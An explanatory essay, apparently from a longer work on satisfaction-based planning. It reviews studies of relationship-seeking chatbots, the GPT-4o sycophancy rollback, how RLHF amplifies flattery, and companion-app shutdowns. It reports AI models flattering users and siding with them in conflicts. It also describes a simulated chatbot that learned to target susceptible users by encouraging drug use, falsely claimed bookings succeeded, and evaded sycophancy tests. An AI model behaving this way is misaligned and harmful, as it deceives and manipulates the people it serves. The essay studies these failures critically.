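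Higher doses of the vector made the chatbot more sycophantic as well as friendlier, meaning that it more often agreed with or praised users without justification. Its score on a standard sycophancy test rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. Some of the apparent effects of friendliness in the trial may therefore be effects of flattery.

### Twenty conversations or one

The main trial recruited a sample of 2,028 adults that matched the British census. They talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of the five doses, to either emotional and personal topics or British political issues, and to a model that either remembered earlier conversations or didn't. This made 20 combinations with about 100 people in each.

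In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered the closing questions a month later. The researchers randomly assigned people to doses within each trial, but not to the trials themselves, so comparisons between one conversation and twenty are less reliable than comparisons between doses.

A third of the people in the main trial had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year. Most of them had used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT.

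### Less appealing, harder to leave

After every conversation, participants rated how engaging the AI was on a scale from 0 to 100. The friendly versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones on the first day, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth session.

The gap in ratings between the friendly and cold versions narrowed, but boredom with the friendly ones explains only about half of this. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 as people got used to them. Participants found both about equally helpful throughout, so the friendly versions seem to have become less appealing without becoming less useful.

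Emotional conversations followed a similar course. At first people found them 2.6 points more engaging than political ones, but averaged over the month there was no clear difference. People also found emotional conversations less helpful, by 4.3 points on average.

Each week, participants also rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. Over the month, it was 6 points higher with the friendly versions. It rose by an average of about 1.9 points a week across all five versions, and faster with the friendly ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people knew their daily conversations were about to end. Some of the distress may therefore be ordinary regret at the end of a routine, though that wouldn't explain why the friendly versions caused more of it.

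Growing attachment isn't necessarily a bad sign. As the excitement of a new friendship fades, people usually come to understand each other better and miss each other more. In the trial, however, people felt less understood by the AI as they became sadder to stop talking to it. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with the friendly versions, though these still scored 10 points higher on average than the cold ones.

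Most people whose AI remembered earlier conversations noticed that it did, but this had no clear effect on how appealing they found the AI or on their health at the end. People also thought the friendly versions were more tailored to them, even when those versions had no memory of them.

### The middle dose

The version at +0.5 was the most engaging and produced the most attachment and the strongest wish for future AI companionship. At +1 people liked the AI less and were less attached to it, perhaps because it claimed experiences it couldn't have had or showed more emotion than they wanted from a machine. The German patient likewise found the highest setting of his stimulator too much.

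A company that adjusted a chatbot to maximise engagement would therefore probably stop well short of the most extreme behaviour, and the result might not look alarming. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 commercial and open models from 2023 to 2025 and found they had become more relationship-seeking each year. The typical 2025 model was about as friendly as the trial's model at a multiplier of 0.28, roughly halfway between its normal behaviour and the setting with the strongest effects.

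### Saying goodbye

At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, then let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Participants' pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took time and earned them nothing extra. The choice is therefore a useful check on what they had said about their feelings.

Forty-four per cent said goodbye. Their separation distress averaged 66 out of 100, compared with 36 for those who left without saying it, so the ratings seem to reflect something that affected behaviour. Among people who had talked to the AI only once, 28% said goodbye. Some of these goodbyes were probably politeness, since people also say please and thank you to chatbots.

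Goodbyes were most common at the +0.5 dose, but they were also fairly common at −1, the coldest, so the friendly versions as a group had no clear lead over the cold ones. People may have been curious how such a formal machine would respond to a farewell. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% at the other doses.

Participants also said how likely they were to seek companionship or emotional support from AI in future. After allowing for their answers before the trial, those who had used the friendly versions scored 5.8 points higher than those who had used the cold ones. Emotional conversations raised the score by 7.4 points compared with political ones. Neither friendliness nor emotional conversation had a clear effect in people who had only one conversation. A month of daily use can therefore make people want to use AI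 more for companionship or support.

Participants who were lonelier and less socially connected at the start found the AI less engaging than others did, but were more interested in AI companionship afterwards. This is worrying for a city that plans to offer AI companions to lonely residents and judge the results by how many keep using them.

### Wanting it more and liking it less

Averages can't show whether the same people who grew sadder at parting also liked the AI less. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated two trends for each participant, using ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was as a proxy for liking, and separation distress as a proxy for wanting.

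| | Liked the AI more over time | Liked the AI less over time |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted it more over time | 44.8% | 23.4% |
| Wanted it less over time | 12.7% | 19.1% |

Kirk and colleagues consider the 23.4% in the top right to show signs of dependency. Overall, 68% of participants wanted the AI more over time and 42.5% liked it less, so about 29% would show both trends if the two were unrelated. The actual share is lower, which means liking and wanting moved together more often than they would by chance, as they do with most things people enjoy.

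The stronger evidence is that the proportion depended on which version people used. Kirk and colleagues express this as the number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed to something for one more person to be harmed. It was 20 for the friendly versions compared with the cold ones.

The study's figures imply that roughly 21% of people using the cold versions showed the dependency pattern, compared with 26% of those using the friendly ones. If 20 people switched from a cold version to a friendly one, about five would show the pattern instead of four. The difference was larger between people who had emotional conversations with a friendly version and people who had political conversations with a cold one. The number needed to harm was 12, meaning one additional person would show the pattern for every 12 in the first group.

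"Harm" here means only that someone's ratings moved in these two directions. Small changes in both could put a person in the group, and the extra sadness in the last week would have put some people there. Kirk and colleagues also compared the size of the gap between wanting and liking. It grew considerably more in the companionship groups, so the result doesn't depend entirely on borderline cases. But no one diagnosed these people with an addiction, and the trial didn't follow them to see whether they later neglected their work or friends.

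### From tool to friend

On a scale from tool (0) to friend (100), people placed the friendly versions 14 points closer to friend than the cold ones, although on average they still saw the AI as more of a tool. They were also 11 points more inclined to think that AI in general seems conscious, and 5 points more inclined to think that it really is.

These changes in belief could affect answers to survey questions unrelated to AI, such as the OECD's question about satisfaction with relationships. A resident who has started to count the chatbot as a friend might give a higher answer than before, even if they know the same people and see them just as often. Whether that is a report-only shift depends on whether a chatbot can be a friend, and the chatbot itself may have made the resident readier to believe that it can.

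### Mood after a conversation, health after a month

Participants also rated their mood immediately before and after talking. After adjusting for their earlier mood, those using the friendly versions felt better afterwards than those using the cold ones, by 2.9 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) likewise found that talking to a chatbot raised immediate well-being more than writing in a journal did, particularly when people discussed something negative, but left open whether the benefit would last.

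Kirk and colleagues gave participants questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the month, then combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Compared with the cold versions, the friendly ones changed emotional health by −0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.10 to 0.06) and social health by 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13). Neither difference was statistically significant.

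The narrow intervals rule out a large benefit as well as a large harm. None of these questionnaires measured satisfaction with life as a whole. If life satisfaction responded like emotional health and had a standard deviation of two points, a friendly AI would be unlikely to raise it by more than about 0.12 points over a cold one. Making the companion warmer would therefore provide very little of the one-point rise promised in the city's mood plan.

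People who had emotional conversations ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.09 standard deviations. At that size, a random person from the emotional group would have better emotional health than one from the political group about 47% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

The difference between the two groups could mean that emotional conversations did harm or that political ones did good. Kirk and colleagues therefore compared both groups with the people who had only one conversation. The emotional group did about as well as those people, and the political group did better by 0.16 standard deviations. They conclude that people who talked about their feelings may have missed a benefit rather than suffered direct harm. This is plausible, but it rests on a non-randomised comparison between the two trials. It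 is also odd that daily talk about government policy should improve anyone's emotional health, and the study can't show why it did.

### Paid users and an older model

Meta released Llama-3.1-70B in 2024, and it was already much smaller than the leading models when the trial took place. The researchers needed a model whose internal numbers they could change, which ruled out most commercial chatbots. A more capable model might remember people better and reply more usefully, so that their sense of being understood grew instead of fading, and they might also find it harder to give up.

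The participants were paid to return each day and talk about assigned subjects. Outside the trial, someone bored with Replika would delete it, while someone who loved it might talk for hours. The trial therefore probably overstates how long an uninterested person would keep using a companion and understates how attached an enthusiast could become. Earlier evidence that AI support works better for people who choose it also suggests that results would differ among real companion users.

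Most participants were also in reasonable mental health, and the researchers monitored them throughout, so the trial provides little evidence about someone in a crisis who talks to a chatbot all night. Kirk and colleagues found that heavy AI users and people who already liked the idea of a friendly AI became more attached than others, whichever version they used. The trial therefore gives no clear evidence that relationship-seeking behaviour affects such people more strongly than it affects everyone else.

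### Advice that people follow

A companion could also improve someone's life by persuading them to do something useful, such as see a doctor or apologise to a sister. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a separate trial from the AI Security Institute, tested whether a chatbot's advice has this effect. In the trial, 2,302 British adults talked for 20 minutes to GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used models. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a comparison group discussed a hobby.

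Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Nearly 60% of the hobby group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions, said the same. Even among people with the most serious problems, 62% said they had followed the advice. The proportion who followed advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7% when the chatbot had information about the person, such as their age and answers to earlier questions. Commercial chatbots may know far more about their users, and *Tailored to you* (2026) has since examined the effects of such personalisation over time.

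Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem reported slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the two groups were about the same and roughly back where they had started. People who followed the advice had improved more than people who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. The most likely reason is that people ready to change something tend both to act on advice and to feel better.

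The advice may still have been useful. Someone who applied for a new job because of the conversation might be waiting for a reply three weeks later. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so Luettgau and colleagues also couldn't compare their participants with people who had talked to nobody. The trial does show that a chatbot can influence what most people do about a personal problem without detectably improving how they feel a few weeks later. But participants reported their own behaviour, and some may have said they took the advice because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it.

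### Ranking the five versions

If the city had to choose its AI companion from the five versions in Kirk and colleagues' trial, their ranking would depend on what the city asked people and when.

| Question | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging was it? | First conversation | Friendly versions lead by 11 points |
| How engaging was it? | Twentieth conversation | Friendly versions lead by 4 points |
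| How helpful was it? | Any time in the month | No clear difference |
| How good do you feel now? | Just after talking | Friendly versions lead by 2.9 points on average |
| How likely are you to seek AI companionship? | End of the month | Friendly versions lead by 5.8 points, with +0.5 highest |
| How sad are you when conversations end? | Weekly | Friendly versions leave people sadder by 6 points on average |
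| How are your emotional and social health? | End of the month | No clear difference |

An evaluator using the month's engagement ratings would choose the version at +0.5. One using emotional health would have no reason to prefer it to a cold version, and one using people's ability to stop without distress would choose a cold version.

The ranking of the friendly and cold versions can also reverse over time, even if the question stays the same. If the evaluator subtracted people's sadness at parting from their rating of how engaging the AI was, the friendly versions would lead by roughly 6 points in the first week and trail by roughly 3 in the fourth, based on the trial's estimates. On engagement alone, the cold versions would catch up after about eleven more sessions if both trends continued unchanged, though novelty may wear off more slowly later.

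Companies usually train chatbots on people's ratings of single, short conversations. These ratings correspond most closely to the first row of the table, where the friendly versions have their largest lead.

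## GPT-4o: training a chatbot on users' approval

In April 2025 OpenAI gave users' ratings more influence over the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people then used each week. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Unlike a satisfaction report, a thumbs-up rates one reply rather than a whole life. But the update still resembles the city's problem more closely than the other cases do, because OpenAI trained the model on people's sincere approval and then relied partly on their approval to decide whether to release it.

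### From ratings to behaviour

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train this base model further on examples of good replies and on people's preferences. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way of training on preferences, in which raters choose between replies to the same message and training makes replies like the chosen ones more likely. This works well for computer code, because a rater can quickly check whether the code runs. It works less well for marriage advice, because the rater knows how the advice sounds but not what happens when someone follows it.

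Nobody can rate every reply, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each reply a number called a reward. If raters prefer reply A to reply B with probability *P*, the usual formula sets A's reward minus B's at ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)). Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

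In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show how this can turn a mild bias among raters into a strong tendency in the chatbot. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

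Imagine that a user states a false belief. Before this training, the chatbot agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing reply in 60% of comparisons, so its reward is higher by ln(1.5), or about 0.41. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5:

| Strength of training (β) | Chance that the chatbot agrees |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
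| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

After the strongest training, users hardly ever get the correction, even though four raters in ten prefer it. The result also depends on how often the chatbot agreed before training. If it had agreed only 0.1% of the time, it would still agree less than 1% of the time at a β of 5.

Even when honest replies have higher rewards on average, strong training can make a model more flattering if a few flattering replies have extremely high rewards, because those replies become much more common. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement in their experiments, and that this changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried.

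Training on approval isn't the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of small open models at different stages of training. Even the base models shifted their answers towards a claim in the question, and shifted further if the claim came from a professor than if it came from someone unreliable. But the base models mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. Every version with further training abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did. That training included examples of good replies as well as preferences, so the preferences may not be the only cause of the increase.

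### What OpenAI changed

On 29 April, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback in the update. Three days later, it gave a fuller explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, covering whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written principles, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

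Adding users' approval as a training signal was reasonable, because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But a new signal also reduces the influence of the others. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6. At 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8.

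OpenAI believes something similar happened. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not report training the same model without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much that signal contributed.

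### Why the company released it

Before release, OpenAI ran the model through offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of replies, and how people used the product. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

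Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, who spend long periods talking to each new model, said that this one felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured it either. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' vague concerns against good figures, and it released the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

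The A/B test was a poor check on the training because both relied on users' approval. If training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had made the model more flattering, a test that counted those ratings would tend to show an improvement. The expert testers came closest to providing an independent check, but OpenAI overruled them.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users found that ChatGPT now endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

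Users liked the model in the test but objected to it days later. A person rating one reply can't see that the model praises nearly everyone's plans, but after the update, millions of people could compare what it had told them. A compliment that is pleasant at first can also make users suspicious when the model keeps repeating it.

OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy, and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block its release. Measuring satisfaction later would catch flattery only if people had grown tired of it by then.

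### Advice that takes the user's side

People who ask for advice about a quarrel often enjoy hearing that they were right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often chatbots tell users this and how it affects them. They first gave 11 leading models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models endorsed what the user had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 of the cases, users of a Reddit forum had agreed that the person asking was in the wrong, but the models sided with that person 51% of the time.

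The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In each of two experiments, about 800 people imagined being in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be at fault, then read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set the chatbot either to endorse the person's actions or to disapprove of them.

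In the imagined conflicts, people who received the sycophantic replies were 62% and 43% more convinced that they were right, and 28% and 21% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. In the real conflicts, they were 25% more convinced and 10% less willing. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

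Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the source more, and in the experiment with real conflicts they were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. In that experiment, participants who received sycophantic replies rated quality about half a point higher on a scale from 1 to 7, but were about half a point less willing to make peace. A company that recorded only the quality ratings would count the sycophantic replies as an improvement.

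Kirk and colleagues couldn't fully separate friendliness from flattery, but Cheng and colleagues varied a chatbot's tone and its agreement with the user separately in one experiment. Agreement changed people's judgement of the conflict, while a warm, human tone had no clear effect. In another experiment, people thought less of a reply if they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Many people described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair, and the more objective people thought their adviser was, the more its support affected them.

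These experiments had no neutral comparison, because readers often took neutral replies as agreement. The gap between the groups could come partly from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than from flattery making them more stubborn. For the real conflicts, Cheng and colleagues say in their 2025 preprint that they deliberately chose fairly minor and ambiguous disputes. The chatbot heard only one side, and some participants may have been in the right, in which case their reluctance to apologise did no harm. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem, but the people in them had no actual friendship to lose. All three experiments measured intentions after a single exchange, and nobody checked whether participants later made up with the other person.

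### A model that picked out susceptible users

Averages can also hide a chatbot that treats a few people much worse than the rest. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced such a chatbot in a simulation some months before the GPT-4o update, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users.

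In one setting, simulated users talked about personal problems, such as a temptation to take drugs. Some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the habit, and others for sound advice. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from clues in their descriptions and encourage the habit, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In another setting, a booking tool failed and users gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

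The average approval rate would hardly reveal the first of these problems. Say 980 of 1,000 users get good advice and approve of it 80% of the time. The other 20 approve of good advice 20% of the time and of encouragement 90% of the time. If the chatbot starts encouraging those 20, overall approval rises from 78.8% to 80.2%. Standard tests for sycophancy also failed to detect the change in the version where 2% of the training users were susceptible.

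Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the booking assistant's training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of travelling.

The main weakness is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. Later research supports parts of the result. Cheng and colleagues showed that real people prefer sycophantic advice, and Shapira and colleagues explained how training can amplify such a preference. The GPT-4o update suggested that this can happen in a commercial product. None of this work tested whether a model trained on real people's ratings would single out the most susceptible users, so that part of the finding has been shown only in simulation.

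### The removal and return of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Many users protested under the slogan #Keep4o, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. By then, according to the company, only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

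These people were defending an earlier, more balanced version, since OpenAI had withdrawn the most sycophantic one in April, so missing the flattery does not fully explain their objections. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of the #Keep4o movement by Lai, who found that people objected partly because they relied on the model for practical tasks and partly because they saw it as an irreplaceable companion. Whether OpenAI let them choose also affected how they judged the change.

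Replika users had a similar experience in February 2023, when the company removed erotic role-play without warning, amid concerns about safety and regulation. Users could still talk to their companions, but many felt that the character they knew had gone. Do and colleagues cite research by De Freitas and others in which users described mourning and worse mental health. When another app, Soulmate, closed after about a week's notice, most of the 58 users the researcher Jaime Banks questioned found the loss emotionally complex. Users often compared it to a death, and they tried to rebuild their companions on other platforms.

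### How much distress, and for how long

Do and colleagues compiled 30 cases between 2023 and 2026 in which companies closed, restricted or altered an AI companion, including Replika's change and the removal of GPT-4o. They had enough data to analyse Reddit discussions for 19 cases, about 7.1 million posts and comments. They used software to detect signs of distress from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it, and adjusted for trends in three unrelated Reddit communities.

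After a typical disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety immediately rose by 10%, and the odds that it expressed stress rose by 6%. If 5% of posts had expressed anxiety before, about 5.5% would do so afterwards. The odds of suicidal expression rose by about 12%, though the 95% interval for this estimate included the possibility of no change. The extra stress faded over the following days. Loneliness and depression showed no clear average increase.

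The effects were larger when a company removed or severely restricted something that supported the relationship. The odds of suicidal expression then rose 46% more than after milder changes, and the odds of loneliness rose 35% more. Practical help, such as letting users export their conversations or keep using an older model for a time, also seemed to matter. When a company offered none, the odds of loneliness rose 49% more than when it offered some, but with only 19 cases the plausible range is 7% to 108%.

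These figures describe what people wrote on Reddit, not how many became ill. A change that upsets users also draws upset people to the forum, so the share of distressed posts can rise even if no individual feels worse. Do and colleagues also included most changes only if there was evidence that users had reacted badly, which probably makes disruption look more harmful than it usually is. But the figures omit the distress of people who lose a companion and tell nobody.

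Even a justified change can hurt people. Safety or legal requirements prompted the change in half of the 30 cases. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chat after a 14-year-old user's suicide led to legal pressure, and some of the excluded users found the loss very distressing. Their distress is a reason to plan such a change carefully, but it doesn't show that the company should have kept open-ended chat available to them.

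### People who lost something useful

Grief at losing a companion is weak evidence about whether it was good for someone, because people grieve for friends who improved their lives and also suffer when they give up opioids.

For some users the loss was probably of the first kind. In interviews that Do and colleagues cite, people described companions that took their feelings seriously and let them practise difficult conversations before having them with other people. A newer model might help in the same ways, but users have to find out whether it does while already under strain. ChatGPT users made a related complaint when OpenAI, aiming to protect them, began automatically transferring conversations about emotional distress to other models. Some found that this interrupted them and moved them away from the model they preferred for such conversations.

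Users also had a fair complaint about control. They had confided in the model for months, and OpenAI could change it overnight. Even someone who thinks the attachment was unwise can accept that OpenAI owed users some notice before removing the model, because it had encouraged them to rely on it.

Users' protests show that they wanted GPT-4o back, but not that it had improved their lives. Better evidence would be whether they were sleeping, working and seeing friends more than before they started using GPT-4o, and whether they still wanted it back after several months without it.

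### Why a city would keep a companion it should not have chosen

Once people are attached to AI companions, anyone who ranks plans by satisfaction will find it harder to justify removing them. Suppose a city's average satisfaction is 6.6 without AI companions and settles at 6.5 once every adult has one. If the city had known this at the start, it would not have introduced them. But if it took them away now, satisfaction would fall to 6.0 in the first month, then rise by 0.1 a month until it was back at 6.6.

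| Period the evaluator considers | Average if the city keeps the companions | Average if it withdraws them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6.50 | 6.10 |
| 1 year | 6.50 | 6.43 |
| 2 years | 6.50 | 6.51 |
| 10 years | 6.50 | 6.58 |

An evaluator that looks a year ahead would keep the companions, and would decide the same way every year. Withdrawing them would start to give the better result only after 21 months. The opioid example had the same structure, but there the drug itself caused the fall when someone stopped taking it. Here the size of the fall depends on how attached people have become, which a company or planner can influence. If a companion made people more dependent without making them any happier, removing it would cause a larger fall, so the evaluator would be more likely to keep it.

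The size of the fall is made up, and a real fall might be much smaller. ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely, although most of them had used ChatGPT for work. Do and colleagues found that distress on Reddit tended to ease after the first shock, but they followed it for only two weeks and did not measure life satisfaction.

The average can also mislead in the opposite direction when few people are attached to a companion. If 0.1% of a million residents lost theirs and each rated their life two points lower, the city's average would fall by 0.002 points. No survey would detect that, even though a thousand people had lost something that mattered to them. A city that decided by the average would therefore drop a helpful companion that only a few people needed, while keeping a harmful one that everyone had grown used to.

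A city could avoid part of this by trying companions on a small group first, with an agreed end date, and asking people how they were doing some months after they stopped. If it later had to withdraw a companion from everyone, it could give notice, let residents keep their conversations, and phase it out. In an experiment that Do and colleagues cite, people who knew beforehand that an interaction with an AI would end felt less loss than people whose interaction ended without warning, especially if they were strongly attached.

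## Comparing the cases: what a planner scored by satisfaction reports would choose

The table compares the seven cases on the four questions posed at the start. Antidepressants and opioids have separate rows because their results differ so much.

| Case | Does reported satisfaction rise? | Does it last? | What else changes? | Do people endorse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressants | Slightly in depressed patients; no sign of it in healthy volunteers | For weeks at least; unclear over years | Some patients recover; others have blunting or sexual problems | Mostly, if the drug helps; blunting makes some people stop |
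| Opioids | Probably, on the first day | No | Dependence, less pleasure in other things, overdoses | Many users want to stop and can't |
| Psilocybin | Uncertain in healthy people; symptoms ease in some patients | Sometimes for months | People report new values; in rare cases psychosis | Often afterwards; hard to judge beforehand |
| Electrodes | Mood can jump several points in minutes | Unknown at euphoric settings | Relief of illness, but also compulsive use or mania | Some patients want more current, then beg to be rid of it |
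| Higher set point | Nobody has tried it | For life, if it works | Perhaps less warning from pain and fear | Nobody can ask an embryo |
| Companion apps | Loneliness falls within minutes; life satisfaction fell in a month-long French trial | Mostly not | Perhaps less time with other people | Many users do; other people never wanted one |
| Relationship-seeking AI | Mood rises slightly after a conversation; no clear effect on emotional health | The lift shrinks within a month | More distress at parting, more interest in AI companionship | Unclear; nearly a quarter wanted it more while liking it less |
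| GPT-4o | Users liked the replies; nobody measured satisfaction with life | Users complained within days | Flattering advice makes people less willing to apologise | Many disliked the April version; others fought to keep the restored one |

Nobody has shown that any of these interventions makes healthy people much more satisfied with their lives for years. The best evidence of benefit comes from people who were ill.

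### Differences the score would miss

If the forecast covered a long enough period, the score would reflect tolerance without a separate adjustment. But this would only lead the planner to replace interventions whose effects fade with ones whose effects last.

The score would not distinguish between good and bad changes in values. Volunteers who took psilocybin said they cared more about other people, while people who spent a month with a friendly chatbot became more interested in AI companionship. Either change could raise later satisfaction reports by making people want what they now have.

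Consent can fail in several ways. Mania can make a patient incompetent, dependence can make stopping unbearable, and a depressed person may refuse help because everything looks hopeless. People who take advice from a flattering chatbot are competent, but many of them think its advice is fair.

Some interventions also affect people who never agreed to them. The friend of a resident with an AI companion may eat alone, and the other person in a quarrel may never get an apology. The relatives of someone taking an antidepressant may be better off because that person is less irritable. Trials that survey only the users don't measure these effects.

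The most important difference between the cases is whether the person was already ill. If they were, an intervention can relieve the illness, and the relief often shows in the rest of their life. But treating patients barely raises the city's average satisfaction score, so a planner would gain more by giving the same treatments to everyone else.

### Choosing the best of a thousand plans

The planner can end up proposing a direct intervention without aiming for one, just by choosing the highest score from a long list. A simple model with invented numbers shows how.

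Each plan changes the city's satisfaction score by *V* + *D*. *V* is the part that reflects a real improvement in people's lives, and *D* is the part that changes only what they report. The two are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero, so the plans have no effect on average. The evaluator sees only the sum and picks the plan with the largest sum out of 1,000.

Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the largest of many normal draws. For 1,000 draws, it is about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of the score is √(var(*V*) + var(*D*)), so multiplying that by 3.24 gives the winner's expected gain. The real share of the gain is

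var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*D*)).

A plan can get the highest satisfaction score because it is good for people or because it inflates their reports. Whichever of these effects varies more between plans will usually account for more of the winning plan's lead.

| Standard deviation of *V* | Standard deviation of *D* | Winner's gain in score | Real benefit | Report-only shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
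| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.31 | 2.77 |

An evaluator that could observe *V* directly would find a plan worth 0.97 points. When *D* varies little, choosing by the score gives a plan almost as good. When *D* varies a lot, the city's forecast rises from 6.6 to 9.7, but residents get only a third of the benefit they could have had.

Direct interventions widen *D* because they can change reports without changing living conditions. Ordinary plans can do this only slightly, for instance when a new tram line makes people optimistic before it opens. A stimulator raised the German patient's rating of his well-being by seven points in one appointment. A planner can also adjust the dose, what therapists talk about or how friendly a chatbot is, and each adjustment adds another plan to the list.

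Only a few of the plans need to be direct interventions. Suppose 950 are ordinary, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for *D*, and 50 are direct interventions, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The best ordinary plan raises the reported score by about 1.0 point, and the best direct intervention raises it by about 2.1. The planner will therefore nearly always choose a direct intervention, whose real benefit will average about 0.21 points, compared with 0.92 for the best ordinary plan.

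So far, *D* has been harmless, but the things that inflate reports may also damage lives, as when a drug lifts people's mood and stops them looking after their children. *V* and *D* are then negatively correlated. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow for this. If *c* is the covariance of *V* and *D*, the real share becomes

(var(*V*) + *c*) / (var(*V*) + var(*D*) + 2*c*).

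They state their result for cases where *V* varies more than *D*. The share is always positive in those cases, so even a strong negative correlation doesn't make the winner harmful on average. The same formula gives the winner's expected benefit when *D* varies more, but the share can then be negative. If the standard deviation is 0.3 for *V* and 0.9 for *D*, the share is negative when the correlation is below −1/3. At −0.5, the winner raises the score by about 2.6 points and makes people's lives about 0.18 points worse.

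### Goodhart's law

The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways this can happen, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. All four could affect the city:

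- Regressional: the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so the highest scorer owes part of its lead to the difference between them. The example with 1,000 plans is of this kind.
- Extremal: the correlation holds in the normal range and fails outside it. Life-satisfaction scales have worked well in populations where hardly anyone has had an electrode at 4 volts.
- Causal: the measure and the goal rise together, but raising the measure doesn't raise the goal. People with good lives tend to be cheerful, but cheering someone up doesn't repair their flat.
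- Adversarial: someone games the measure, for example by scheduling the survey just after the morning injection.

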